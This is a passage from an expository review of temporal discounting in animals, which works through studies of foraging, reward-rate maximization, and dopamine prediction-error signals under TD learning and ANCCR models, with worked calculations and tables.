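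- In a standard choice, the short-term rates are 2/5 = 0.40 and 4/15 = 0.27 units per second, so the animal takes the smaller reward. Over the long run it would earn 2/25 = 0.08 units per second, when the larger reward would have brought 4/35 = 0.11.
- In a patch, the animal gets the first 2 units after 5 seconds and then decides whether to stay. Staying brings 2 more units in 10 seconds, a rate of 0.20. Leaving brings 2 units after 25 seconds, a rate of 0.08. The animal stays and earns the higher long-run rate.

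In the patch, the short-term rule always makes the best long-run choice. Suppose the patch pays a units after t₁ seconds and a total of A units after t₂ seconds, and travel takes τ seconds. The rule favors staying when (A − a)/(t₂ − t₁) is greater than a/(τ + t₁). This is equivalent to A/(τ + t₂) being greater than a/(τ + t₁), which means that staying gives the higher long-run reward rate. Natural selection could therefore favor a rule that looks shortsighted in the laboratory, if animals in the wild mostly decide whether to stay or move on.

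Stephens and Anderson tested blue jays in both situations, and the birds came closer to the highest long-run rate in the patch version. But Blanchard and Hayden cite two later studies from Stephens's group, published in 2003 and 2009, that found differences between foraging and standard choice beyond those the short-term rule predicts. The rule is also the limiting case w = 0, in which value is inversely proportional to delay. Namboodiri and colleagues point out that this corresponds to an infinite k, whereas every discounting study has measured a finite one. Mazur had already rejected this reciprocal equation in a 2007 experiment with rats.

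Carter and Redish (2016) made a similar comparison in *Rats value time differently on equivalent foraging and delay-discounting tasks*. Their rats came closer to maximizing long-run reward rate when foraging, and discount functions fitted to the delay-discounting task did not predict their foraging behavior. Greater patience in foraging tasks therefore appears in monkeys, rats and jays.

### The cost of time

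In these accounts, the hyperbola is partly the result of a mistake. Sutlief, Walters and colleagues (2025), in *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, ask what discount function an animal would appear to have if it maximized reward rate without error. They consider an agent that repeatedly has the chance to pursue a reward r_in that takes time t_in. Between pursuits, it spends an average time t_out and earns an average reward r_out, at a rate ρ_out = r_out/t_out. If it always accepts the pursuit, its overall reward rate is

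ρ = (r_in + r_out)/(t_in + t_out)

The value of the pursuit is the immediate reward, v, that would give the agent the same overall rate if it took that instead. An immediate reward takes no time, so v must satisfy (v + r_out)/t_out = ρ. Combining this with the equation for ρ gives

v = r_in − ρt_in

The agent subtracts the cost of the time, which is the reward it would earn on average over t_in seconds. If ρ were a fixed number, value would fall in a straight line as the delay grew. But ρ includes the pursuit itself, and a longer delay lowers it, so each extra second costs less than the one before. Substituting for ρ and dividing by r_in gives the apparent discount function:

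D = (1 − ρ_out t_in/r_in)/(1 + t_in/t_out)

If the agent earns nothing outside the pursuit, the numerator is 1, and the function is exactly a hyperbola with k = 1/t_out. With t_out = 10 seconds, k is 0.1 per second. A reward of 4 units after a 10-second delay then gives an overall rate of 4/(10 + 10) = 0.2 units per second. At that rate, the agent forgoes 0.2 × 10 = 2 units by waiting, which leaves a value of 2, half the reward's size. An immediate reward of 2 units every 10 seconds would give the same rate.

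Outside reward makes the curve steeper. The table shows D for a t_out of 10 seconds, first with no outside reward and then with an outside rate of 0.1 units per second.

| Delay (s) | No outside reward | Outside reward, 4-unit option | Outside reward, 8-unit option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
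| 60 | 0.14 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

The 4-unit option is worth nothing at 40 seconds because it then pays 0.1 units per second, the same as the outside rate. At longer delays the agent should refuse it. An ordinary hyperbola cannot represent this because it never reaches zero. The larger reward also keeps a greater fraction of its value, so the agent would show a magnitude effect. Neither Green and colleagues nor Calvert and colleagues found one in pigeons or rats. Their results would fit the theory if the animals earned nothing outside the delayed option, but Sutlief and colleagues expect outside reward to be above zero in most animal experiments that offer a range of options.

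The theory also predicts some preference reversals. With t_out = 5 seconds and no outside reward, a reward of 2 units after 1 second yields 0.33 units per second, and a reward of 4 units after 10 seconds yields 0.27. Adding 20 seconds to both delays changes the rates to 0.08 and 0.11, so the larger reward becomes the better choice. Sutlief and colleagues conclude that such a reversal is not a sign of irrationality.

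However, that conclusion applies only to reversals between conditions. If the agent waits the 20 seconds first and then chooses, the wait is still part of every cycle, and the rates are still 0.08 and 0.11. A perfect rate maximizer would keep preferring the larger reward and would have no reason to precommit, but some of the pigeons in Rachlin and Green's and Ainslie's experiments did precommit. A perfect rate maximizer also wouldn't discount in padded trials, where t_in and the time after the reward add up to a constant. The animals in those experiments were either not seeking a high rate or misjudging it.

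Sutlief and colleagues accept that animals make errors and try to identify them. In earlier research, animals seemed close to optimal when accepting or refusing a single offer but too impatient when choosing between two. To explain this difference, Sutlief and colleagues propose that animals judge reward rates correctly both inside and outside a pursuit but give too little weight to the time spent outside it. They call this the Malapportionment Hypothesis.

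Suppose an animal can take 2 units after 2.5 seconds or 4.75 units after 8 seconds, and between pursuits spends 10 seconds earning 3 units. Always taking the larger option brings 7.75 units every 18 seconds, or 0.43 per second, and always taking the smaller one brings 5 units every 12.5 seconds, or 0.40 per second. An animal that counts the outside period as 3 seconds with 0.9 units still has the correct outside rate of 0.3 units per second, but it estimates 0.51 for the larger option and 0.53 for the smaller one, so it picks the smaller one. It would still correctly accept either option offered alone, because each option's own rate (0.59 for the larger, 0.80 for the smaller) is above 0.3.

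The same error can produce precommitment. In the earlier example, a 20-second wait before the choice counts fully if the animal decides before the wait, but counts as outside time if it decides after. With a weight of 0.2 on outside time, the animal prefers the 4 units when deciding before the wait (0.13 against 0.09 units per second) and the 2 units when deciding after it (0.33 against 0.27). The hypothesis can therefore account for both the impatience and the change of mind, but Sutlief and colleagues fitted it to a pattern already in the literature and report no new experiment that tests it.

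Namboodiri and colleagues had earlier proposed a related theory, in which an animal maximizes reward rate over a limited window of its recent past plus the delay it is considering. Sutlief and colleagues explain that the resulting equation has the same form as their own, but with the length of the window in place of t_out. With no reward in a 10-second window, k is 0.1 per second regardless of the time between trials. Sutlief and colleagues object that the window can include earlier rewards from the same option the animal is considering. The animal would then overestimate what it could earn elsewhere and refuse too many offers, as well as choosing impatiently.

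### Evidence for a preference for early reward

If k were 1/t_out, lengthening the interval between trials should make animals much more patient. Sutlief and colleagues cite several studies in which shorter intervals went with steeper discounting, which gives some support for the direction of the effect. But the effect was much smaller than predicted in *Influences of delay and rate of reinforcement on discrete-trial choice* (1985), in which Mazur, Snyderman and Coe let pigeons choose between two keys. The red key brought food after a fixed delay, followed by an interval before the next trial. The green key brought food after an adjusting delay, with no interval afterward. When the red key's interval was raised from 0 to 60 seconds, a bird maximizing its reward rate should have accepted about 60 seconds more delay on the green key. The green delay at which the birds were indifferent between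 the keys rose only slightly, and discounting the rewards on later trials could account for most of the rise.

A pigeon that gave very little weight to time after the reward could also have behaved this way. Mazur's later tests of diet theory, published in 2007 and 2008, challenge rate maximization more directly. Diet theory predicts that an animal that meets food items one at a time should accept a slow item only if it yields more food per second than continuing to search would. In *Choice in a successive-encounters procedure and hyperbolic decay of reinforcement* (2007), pigeons completed a search period and then met an option with a short or a long delay to food, which they could accept or refuse. Mazur changed the delays while keeping the overall reward rates the same, so diet theory predicted no change in how often the birds accepted the long option. In every comparison, their choices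 changed as hyperbolic discounting predicted.

Suppose, for example, that refusing an item means food comes 22 seconds later. An animal that discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 per second values that food at 4% of what it would be worth immediately. If the food instead comes after 3 seconds half the time and after 41 seconds the other half, the average wait is still 22 seconds, but the average value rises to 14%. This animal should then refuse more often, while one that cares only about its long-run reward rate should not change. These results also weaken the idea that animals make nearly optimal decisions about single offers, which the Malapportionment Hypothesis was meant to explain.

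Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019), in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*, tested rats on a series of patch tasks in which a lever press brought sugar water and a nose poke at the other end of the chamber began a delay before a full patch became available. Eight rats took part in four experiments:

- When travel took 30 seconds instead of 10, the rats stayed for about 1.9 more harvests, a change in the direction the marginal value theorem predicts. But they took about 3.4 more harvests per patch than the optimum.
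- When the reward shrank by 16 microliters per harvest instead of 8, they left about 2.6 harvests earlier, which also follows the theorem, though they again stayed too long.
- When the researchers doubled all the rewards and all the times, the rats stayed for about 1.9 more harvests, although the reward rates had not changed.
- When the researchers put a 3-second delay before the reward and shortened the delay after it by the same amount, the rats left about 2.3 harvests earlier. Each harvest still took 15 seconds, so a rate maximizer should not have changed its behavior.

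The last result also counts against two other explanations for staying too long, a dislike of leaving and a declining appetite for larger amounts, because neither depends on whether a delay comes before or after the reward. Discounting and underweighting of post-reward delays both predict the result.

To separate those two, Kane and colleagues gave eight other rats a patch task with a post-reward delay of either 3 or 12 seconds. The rats left about 1.4 harvests earlier with the longer delay, so they noticed it. If they had underestimated it, they should have overstayed more when it was long, but the difference in overstaying was small (0.34 harvests, with a standard error of 0.29) and not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that there was no difference, because there were only eight rats and the estimate is compatible with anything from slight understaying to about one extra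 harvest.

The same rats then chose between 40 microliters after 1 second and 40, 80 or 120 microliters after 1, 2, 4 or 6 seconds. In one version, the post-reward delay was constant, so choosing a longer wait lowered the reward rate. In the other, all trials were equally long. Longer waits made the rats less likely to choose the delayed reward in both versions, but the effect was about 37% weaker when trials were equally long. An animal maximizing its long-run rate should have ignored the wait when trials were equally long, and an animal that ignored post-reward delays should have treated both versions alike, so neither account fits the rats' choices.

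An animal that discounts all its future rewards would show this intermediate pattern. Kane and colleagues compared models of such discounting with several models of misjudged time. A quasi-hyperbolic model, here a weighted sum of a fast and a slow exponential, fit best in both tasks, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. In the patch tasks, the three best-fitting models all produced hyperbolic preferences. In the choice task, a standard hyperbola came second, ahead of the models in which rats misjudged delays.

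The researchers then tested whether a model fitted to one task could predict choices in the other. For three of the eight rats, discount functions fitted to foraging predicted new choices in the standard task better than functions fitted to the standard task itself. For all eight, functions fitted to the standard task predicted foraging less well than functions fitted to foraging. The tasks therefore shared some structure, but not a single discount curve that could be measured in one and applied to the other without losing accuracy.

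These rats overstayed more clearly than Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys, and the two studies support different conclusions about whether foraging reveals a preference for early reward. The difference could be due to species or to the tasks, since the rats faced much longer delays between harvests. Kane and colleagues also suggest that earlier models failed to generalize to foraging because they left out rewards on later trials. When they included those rewards in their models of the standard task, the fit improved and the estimated discount rates fell for every type of discount function. But for six of the eight rats, the quasi-hyperbolic model that left out later rewards predicted foraging better, so including them does not by itself reconcile the results.

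### From k to a time preference

A fitted discount rate, k, describes an animal's choices under the timing of one experiment. To treat it as a time preference, a researcher must assume that the animal cares only about the next reward and is not trying to earn more per minute. Ignoring later rewards makes discounting look steeper than it is, and Kane and colleagues found lower rates when their models included those rewards. Ignoring the animal's efforts to earn more per minute matters most when trials differ in length, but the same error can occur in trials of equal length if the animal underweights the delays after rewards. Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys left patches early, which suggests that the resulting overestimate of discounting can be large.

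Rate maximization alone does not fully explain the discount rate k, because Kane and colleagues' rats preferred early reward even when waiting did not reduce their long-run reward. How much of a given k reflects that preference depends on the animal and the task, and measuring it requires varying the delays before and after the reward separately. Without that test, k may be higher in one experiment than in another only because the trials were shorter or the post-reward delays were less noticeable, even if the animals value the future equally.

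## Do dopamine signals discount as temporal-difference learning predicts?

Fitting k requires choices, but discounting can also be measured without them by recording from dopamine neurons. The experimenter presents a cue that predicts a reward after a known delay and measures how strongly the neurons respond. If the neurons signal the reward prediction error of TD learning, their response to the cue should decrease exponentially with the delay.

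### Predictions for the cue and the reward

In a trained TD learner with a discount factor of γ per second, an unexpected cue that predicts a reward of size R in T seconds produces a prediction error of about Rγ^T. With γ = 0.9, the errors for delays of 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds are about 0.81R, 0.66R, 0.43R and 0.19R.

The reward should produce almost no error, however long the wait, because the predicted value rises as the reward gets closer and is almost R one step before it arrives. This requires the learner to know when the reward is due. If the reward comes late, the error should be negative at the expected time and positive when the reward arrives. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports this pattern in dopamine neurons, whose activity dips at the original time and rises at the new one.

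TD learning also predicts that the cue response reflects the sum of all future rewards, each discounted by its delay. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) describes a multistep task in which monkeys' dopamine responses closely followed this sum, minus what earlier stimuli had led the monkeys to expect.

### Delayed rewards in monkeys and rats

Shunsuke Kobayashi and Wolfram Schultz tested the predictions about delay in *Influence of reward delays on responses of dopamine neurons* (2008). They trained monkeys on cues that were each followed by the same amount of reward, but after a different delay of 2, 4, 8 or 16 seconds. In choice tests, they varied the size of an early reward to find the monkeys' indifference points. Rewards after 4, 8 and 16 seconds were worth about 25%, 50% and 75% less to the monkeys than a reward after 2 seconds. A hyperbola fitted these choices significantly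 better than an exponential.

The table compares the rounded values with a hyperbola (k = 0.25 per second) and an exponential (r = 0.116 per second), both scaled to equal 1 at 2 seconds.

| Delay (s) | Value from choices | Hyperbola | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The hyperbola matches the two middle delays better, but at 16 seconds the monkeys' value lies halfway between the two curves. The difference in fit is real but small, and would have been even smaller if the longest delay had been 8 seconds.

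The dopamine neurons' responses to the cues also fell steadily as the delay grew, and the drop looked the same as that for a smaller reward. This suggests that delay affects these neurons by reducing the value of the reward. Their responses to the reward itself grew with the delay. Hyperbolic functions generally fitted the neural responses better than exponential ones.

The response to the reward grows with delay, which conflicts with the simple TD prediction of almost no error at any delay. Schultz suggests that this growth could come from uncertainty about when the reward is due. If a learner with γ = 0.9 per second still expects to wait another 2 seconds when the reward arrives, its prediction is 0.81R and the error is 0.19R. If its timing is off by only a quarter of a second, the error is 0.03R. Expecting the reward too early matters more, because the learner may have stopped expecting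 it by the time it comes.

Fiorillo, Newsome and Schultz (2008) found in *The temporal precision of reward prediction in dopamine neurons* that the timing of the prediction error signal becomes less precise as the delay between cue and reward grows. Poor timing can therefore explain at least part of the rise, and a TD learner with an imperfect clock would show it too.

Schultz's alternative explanation is that the neurons compare the full reward R with the discounted value predicted at the cue. With k = 0.25 per second, that prediction is 0.67R for a 2-second delay and 0.20R for a 16-second delay, so the errors at the reward would be 0.33R and 0.80R. This would be harder to reconcile with TD learning, because a TD learner's prediction rises during the wait instead of staying at its initial value.

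In *Dopamine neurons encode the better option in rats deciding between differently delayed or sized rewards* (2007), Matthew Roesch, Donna Calu and Geoffrey Schoenbaum used odors to signal to rats whether sucrose would come after half a second or after a longer delay that varied from 1 to 7 seconds. Dopamine neurons that were sensitive to reward size stayed more active for several seconds after the short-delay odor than after the long-delay one. This supports the idea that the same neurons combine size and delay into one value. However, comparing short and long delays cannot show the shape of the discount curve, and the long delay was also less predictable.

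Even recordings at several delays may not show the shape of the discount curve. In *Single caudate neurons encode temporally discounted value for formulating motivation for action* (2021), Hori, Mimura and colleagues recorded from monkeys' caudate nucleus, part of the striatum, while cues signaled the size of a reward and its delay of 0, 3.3 or 6.9 seconds. The monkeys made more mistakes when they expected a small or late reward, and a hyperbola predicted the error rates better than an exponential in all ten monkeys tested. Of 100 neurons that responded to the cue, 27 had firing rates that followed the hyperbolic value and 25 had firing rates that followed the exponential value, so the recordings distinguished the curves less clearly than the behavior did.

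### A hyperbolic average and a single discount factor

If delaying a reward from 2 to 4 seconds removes 25% of its value, a single discount factor would leave 42% of the 2-second value at 8 seconds and 13% at 16 seconds. Kobayashi and Schultz's monkeys valued rewards at about 50% and 25% after those delays. If the average dopamine response follows a similar curve, a TD model with one discount factor γ cannot match it at both short and long delays.

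The TD update compares one prediction with the next, and it makes the cue response fall exponentially with delay only under some further assumptions. One is that every neuron uses the same discount factor, γ. If γ varies between neurons, averaging their responses can produce a non-exponential curve, as averaging across animals can. Another is that the learner divides a wait into short steps of equal length. The agent Kurth-Nelson and Redish simulated chose hyperbolically when it treated the whole wait as one state.

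It also matters whether the number of spikes is proportional to the prediction error. *Dopamine reward prediction-error signalling* (Schultz, 2016) divides the dopamine response into a brief early part, which many kinds of stimuli produce, and a later part that reflects subjective value. When cues predicted delayed rewards, the early part varied little with the delay. Measuring both parts together therefore adds a roughly constant amount to the signal for discounted value.

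The constant early part of the response can make exponential discounting look hyperbolic. Suppose the later part falls exponentially with r = 0.2 per second, and the early part always adds 15% of the later part's response to an immediate reward. The total responses at 4, 8 and 16 seconds are then 0.73, 0.43 and 0.23 of the response to the 2-second cue. Without the early part, they would be 0.67, 0.30 and 0.06. The total falls more slowly at long delays because the early part makes up most of the remaining response. Measuring only the later part would reduce this problem.

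### A circuit that computes a temporal difference

A more direct test of TD learning is to control the value signal and see how dopamine neurons respond. Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025), in *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, did this in mice. They used light to activate chosen cells, mainly in the lateral nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum.

They first replaced the reward with artificial stimulation of the dopamine fibers. An odor came shortly before the stimulation, and over many sessions the dopamine system began to respond to the odor. Dopamine also dipped when the expected stimulation did not come. These responses were only about 5% as large as the response to unexpected water, perhaps because the stimulation was weak and confined to one side of the brain. The odor also came to activate striatal neurons with D1 dopamine receptors. These neurons stayed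 active while the mouse waited and did not respond to the dopamine itself, as a prediction of value should.

The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in untrained mice. To see what TD learning predicts, consider a short time step Δt with no reward. The prediction error is

γ^Δt V(t + Δt) − V(t) ≈ Δt × [dV/dt + (ln γ)V]

where γ is the discount factor per second. If γ = 1, ln γ is zero, and only changes in value produce an error. If γ is below 1, ln γ is negative, so a value that stays constant produces a steady negative error. A learner that has waited a second should be closer to the reward, and if its prediction has not risen, things have gone worse than expected.

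Researchers tested this with seven patterns of stimulation, including steady trains of light pulses at different frequencies and ramps that sped up or slowed down. Dopamine rose when steady stimulation began, settled below its baseline while the stimulation continued, and fell when it ended. It settled lower when the stimulation was stronger. A model that applied the TD formula once and then smoothed the result accounted for 81% of the variance in dopamine release in new data. Fixing γ at 1 made the predictions worse, and more complex versions of the model did not improve them.

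The discount factor comes from the balance between two parts of the dopamine response. A brief pulse of D1 activity produces a quick rise in dopamine activity, with area P, followed by a dip, with area N. In a simplified version of this response, the dip comes Δ seconds after the rise, and the total response to a changing value is

P × V(t) − N × V(t − Δ)

Dividing by N gives (P/N)V(t) − V(t − Δ), which is the TD error with γ^Δ = P/N. The discount factor per second is therefore γ = (P/N)^(1/Δ). If the two parts are 0.1 seconds apart and P/N is 0.94, γ is 0.54 per second and the time horizon τ is 1.6 seconds. Raising P/N to 0.97 raises γ to 0.74 and doubles τ to 3.3 seconds. A small change in P/N could make an animal's learning much more farsighted, but a small error in measuring P/N would also greatly change the estimates of γ and τ.

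Campbell and colleagues estimated a γ of 0.53 per second. They note that Masset and colleagues found a similar value, 0.56, in mice waiting for rewards, but that Sousa and colleagues found about 0.9, also in mice. The two lower estimates imply very steep discounting. With γ = 0.53, a reward 8 seconds away would be worth only 2% as much as one 2 seconds away, whereas Kobayashi and Schultz's monkeys valued the later reward half as much as the earlier one. Mice may be less patient than monkeys, or artificial stimulation may not reproduce natural activity, but the gap is a reason not to treat 0.53 as a general discount rate for dopamine neurons.

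A circuit with a fixed balance would still learn an exponential discount function, like any TD learner with a single γ. Campbell and colleagues suggest that many dopamine neurons with different balances could together produce hyperbolic discounting, but they did not test this idea or connect the balance to an animal's choices.

Another of their experiments linked this part of the brain to natural rewards. When they used a drug to silence neurons in the lateral nucleus accumbens, dopamine neurons responded less to an odor that predicted water and more to the predicted water. The dopamine neurons' response to unpredicted water did not change in this way. TD learning predicts this pattern if the drug removes part of the expected value.

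### Learning backward from rewards

Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed an alternative to TD learning in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (2022). In their model, called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), the animal looks back after a reward for events that might have caused it. Dopamine in the model signals an event's importance as a possible cause or effect rather than a TD error.

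The model first learns p(c|r), how often a cue c came before a reward r. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how often the reward follows the cue:

p(r|c) = p(c|r) × p(r)/p(c)

Suppose a tone precedes 90% of rewards, rewards come once a minute, and the tone comes twice a minute. The chance that a tone is followed by a reward is then 0.9 × 1/2 = 45%. The animal can predict this even though it updated its memory of the tone only when rewards arrived.

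Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested a consequence of this model in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*. To combine p(c|r) with p(r)/p(c), the animal should estimate both from the same stretch of past experience. It updates p(r)/p(c) continuously but p(c|r) only at rewards. If rewards are ten times rarer, each one must change p(c|r) ten times as much to cover the same stretch. The amount learned per reward should therefore be proportional to the time between rewards.

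Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water about a second later. The groups differed in the time between trials. The last column of the table shows this time multiplied by the average number of trials before the mice began licking in response to the tone.

| Time between trials (s) | Trials to learn | Approximate total time (min) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 176 | 88 |
| 60 | 94 | 94 |
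| 300 | 16.7 | 84 |
| 600 | 8.8 | 88 |
| 3,600 | 3.6 | 216 |

The total time needed to learn hardly changed as the interval between trials increased from 30 to 600 seconds, so removing nine out of ten trials did not slow learning. Mice with an hour between trials learned in fewer trials than any other group, but they needed more than the 1.3 trials expected if the number fell in strict proportion to the increase in interval. The dopamine response to the tone followed a similar pattern, appearing after about 36 trials in the 60-second group and 3.6 trials in the 600-second group.

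The researchers checked several other explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned no faster per trial than the ordinary 60-second group, so having few rewards each day was not the cause. Keeping such mice in the apparatus for another 55 minutes did not speed up their learning either. In PsyPost's *Neuroscientists just upended our understanding of Pavlovian learning*, the senior researcher, Vijay Mohan Namboodiri, said that the team had expected the first experiments to contradict its model. That makes the results better evidence for the model than a fit to known results would be.

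This counts more against a constant learning rate than against the TD update itself. Burke and colleagues compared models by Akaike's information criterion, where lower is better. ANCCR scored best, at 347.2, and a TD model with a constant learning rate scored 445.5. When they made the TD model's learning rate proportional to the time between rewards, its score improved to 352.7. ANCCR still fitted better, but most of the gap came from the learning rate, which the TD update does not specify. TD learning did not predict the proportional rule, but it can include it. In a simple task, the learning rate affects how quickly values settle but not what they settle at.

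The size of the dopamine response after learning is harder for TD models to explain. Relative to each mouse's largest response to the reward, the response to the tone was 0.31 in the 60-second group, 0.47 in the 600-second group and 0.98 in the 3,600-second group, although the delay from tone to reward was the same. A TD learner might respond less to the tone when rewards are frequent, because it already expects another one soon. But this effect should be small. If the next tone is equally likely at every moment and comes after m seconds on average, the fully learned error at the tone is

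D × R × m/(m + (1 − D)/r)

where D = exp(−rd) and d is the delay from tone to reward. For any positive r, (1 − D)/r is less than d. With d = 1.25 seconds and m = 60 seconds, the frequent rewards therefore lower the response by about 2% at most. The TD model with the adjusted learning rate also failed to reproduce the differences between the groups.

### Replies from TD theorists

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) answered the earlier case for ANCCR with an experiment on extra rewards in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that an odor, A, led to water 75% of the time. One group then received extra water without warning, while another received the same extra water after a different odor, C. Licking and dopamine responses to odor A both fell sharply in the first group. In the second group, licking did not change and the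 dopamine response fell only slightly.

Standard measures of how strongly odor A and water are associated, whether calculated forward from the odor or backward from the water, are the same for both groups, so they cannot explain the dopamine responses. ANCCR could not explain them either. A TD model can if it includes the time between trials. In this model, the response to odor A is the value after the odor minus the value just before it. Unannounced water could come at any moment, which raises the value before the odor and so reduces the response. Water announced by odor C raises that earlier value less, because the water is still some seconds away when odor C appears and is therefore discounted.

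The best model assumed that a mouse is unsure whether it is still early in the gap between trials or close to the next one, and that it becomes more confident that the next trial is close as time passes. This model worked with discount factors that earlier studies had reported, while a simpler model with only one state for the gap needed steeper discounting. The better model also predicts that the response to odor A should fall further if water follows odor C sooner.

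The dopamine recordings came from only eight mice in the first group and five in the second, but the two groups differed clearly. Microstimuli, the way of representing time that Burke and colleagues later used in their TD model, did not fit Qian and colleagues' data, so that model's poor score is weak evidence against TD learning in general. But Qian and colleagues' model does not explain why learning per trial should be proportional to the time between rewards.

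Campbell and colleagues offer their circuit experiment as another reply, because it shows the TD computation in the connections between the striatum and dopamine neurons. The experiment is good evidence that dopamine neurons respond to changes in their input as TD learning requires, but it is less decisive about how animals learn what that input should be. Stimulating dopamine fibers strengthened the response of D1 neurons to an earlier odor, but learning backward from rewards could also have this effect.

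### Fixed discounting or a changing memory

The two theories differ on whether discounting should depend on how often rewards occur. In the circuit that Campbell and colleagues describe, γ depends on the balance of the dopamine response, so a cue should keep the same discounted value whether rewards are frequent or rare, unless something changes that balance. In ANCCR, a reward can strengthen only the cues that the animal still remembers. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* explains that these memories last longer in the model when events are rare.

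For example, suppose the memory of a cue fades exponentially with a time constant of 10 seconds. If a reward arrives 10 seconds after the cue, the memory has 37% of its strength left. If events are rarer and the time constant is 100 seconds, it has 90% left. An experimenter would see less discounting in the second case, although the animal's preference for early reward had not changed. Rate maximization also predicts less discounting in choices when events are rarer, but the pigeons that Mazur, Snyderman and Coe tested were much less sensitive to the time between trials than it predicts.

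Burke and colleagues did not directly test this prediction, because they varied the time between rewards but kept the delay after the tone constant. A direct test would measure dopamine responses to cues for several delays, with rewards frequent in some sessions and rare in others. If γ is fixed, the ratio between the responses to cues for 2-second and 16-second delays should be about the same in both kinds of session, as long as the time between trials is much longer than the delays. If the ratio were closer to 1 when rewards were rare, the discount rate measured from dopamine would depend on how often rewards come, as k can when it is estimated from choices.

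## Do dopamine neurons share one discount rate?

If the discount factor, γ, varies between dopamine neurons, their average response could follow a hyperbola even if each neuron discounts exponentially. To test this, researchers must measure each neuron's response to cues that predict rewards after several different delays. Two teams published such measurements in June 2025.

### Discounting in single neurons

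In the experiment by Masset and colleagues, eight mice smelled one of four odors on each trial. Water followed after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds, depending on the odor. A green screen lit up 1.25 seconds before the odor, so the mice already knew that a trial had begun and learned only the delay from the odor. Trials began 17 to 20 seconds apart whatever the delay, so a longer wait did not lower the reward rate. The mice's dopamine neurons were sensitive to light, so the researchers could identify them by their rapid firing after a flash.

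The researchers identified 78 dopamine neurons and analyzed 50. They dropped 17 because the fitted curves failed to predict held-out trials, and the other 11 because they fired too little or lay outside the target area. Many of the poorly fitted neurons also lacked a strong response to reward. The results therefore describe neurons that resemble the standard picture of a dopamine neuron, and some dopamine neurons may not resemble it.

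For each neuron, the researchers fitted two formulas to the firing rate between 0.1 and 0.4 seconds after the odor:

exponential: b + a × γ^t

hyperbolic: b + a/(1 + kt)

Here t is the delay, b is a baseline and a is the neuron's gain, or how strongly it responds to value. Across the 50 neurons, the exponential fitted significantly better. The discount factors averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. The time horizon τ is about 1 second for a neuron one standard deviation below the average and about 3.8 seconds for a neuron one standard deviation above it. Some neurons responded strongly only to the odor for the shortest delay, while others responded a little less with each longer delay.

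Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, found similar diversity in another laboratory. The two teams coordinated their work, according to Champalimaud Foundation's *Many Possible Futures* (2025), but recorded from different animals. Sousa's doctoral thesis, *Signatures and Consequences of Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2024), describes the experiment, which recorded 43 identified dopamine neurons in six mice and used odors to signal delays of 0, 1.5, 3 and 6 seconds. Estimates from two random halves of each neuron's trials agreed closely, so noise does not explain the differences between neurons. Five neurons had discount factors reliably above 1, meaning they responded more strongly to later rewards. Three of these five had no trials with the 0-second delay, so their estimates may be wrong.

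The evidence that neurons differ is therefore stronger than the evidence for the value of any neuron's γ. Sousa's neurons had much higher discount factors on average, at about 0.9 per second. Part of the gap could come from differences in the fitted formulas, because Sousa describes each neuron's curve with only a discount factor and a gain, without a baseline. Including a baseline can account for the response that remains at long delays, so the fitted exponential is steeper and the discount factor lower.

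The baseline also makes the exponential curve hard to tell apart from the hyperbolic one. The table compares a hyperbola with k = 1 per second and an exponential with γ = 0.58 per second, a gain of 0.72 and a baseline of 0.10.

| Delay (s) | Hyperbola | Exponential with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 3.75 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 9.375 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

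At the four delays Masset and colleagues used, the curves differ by no more than 0.02. Each formula also has three adjustable constants and is fitted to only four delays. The exponential's advantage was consistent enough across neurons that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the comparison is weak for any one neuron.

### The dispute over zero delay

The two curves in the table differ most at zero delay, so the choice of a zero-delay measurement can determine which curve fits better. Kobayashi and Schultz found that hyperbolas generally fitted monkeys' dopamine responses better. Masset and colleagues argue that this result probably depended on using unannounced rewards as the zero-delay point. Dopamine neurons respond strongly to unannounced rewards, and part of that response may reflect surprise or salience instead of value.

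Exponential discounting can look hyperbolic if a neuron's response to an unannounced reward is inflated. Suppose the neuron's responses to cues fall exponentially with delay at 0.1 per second, but its response to an unannounced reward is 1.5 times what the reward's value alone would produce. Divided by that response, its responses to cues for 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds are 0.55, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.13. A hyperbola with k = 0.34 per second is within 0.05 of all four numbers. No simple exponential that starts at 1 is within 0.1 of all of them.

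This objection is a good reason to doubt that single neurons discount hyperbolically, but it does not show that the monkeys' neurons discounted exponentially. Leaving out the zero-delay point removes a possible bias, but also the measurement that would best separate the two curves. The objection does not apply to the monkeys' choices, because the hyperbolic pattern there appeared in comparisons with a reward after 2 seconds. Sousa's odor for an immediate reward could avoid the problem, since it gives a zero-delay response to a cue, but Sousa's analysis assumed that each neuron discounts exponentially.

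### Reading reward timing from many discount rates

If neurons do have different discount factors, together they carry information that one neuron cannot. With two discount factors, an agent can tell a small, early reward from a large, late one. Suppose a reward of size R is t steps away, and the agent has learned its value with discount factors of 0.6 and 0.9 per step. The values are R × 0.6^t and R × 0.9^t, and dividing the second by the first gives

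(0.9/0.6)^t = 1.5^t

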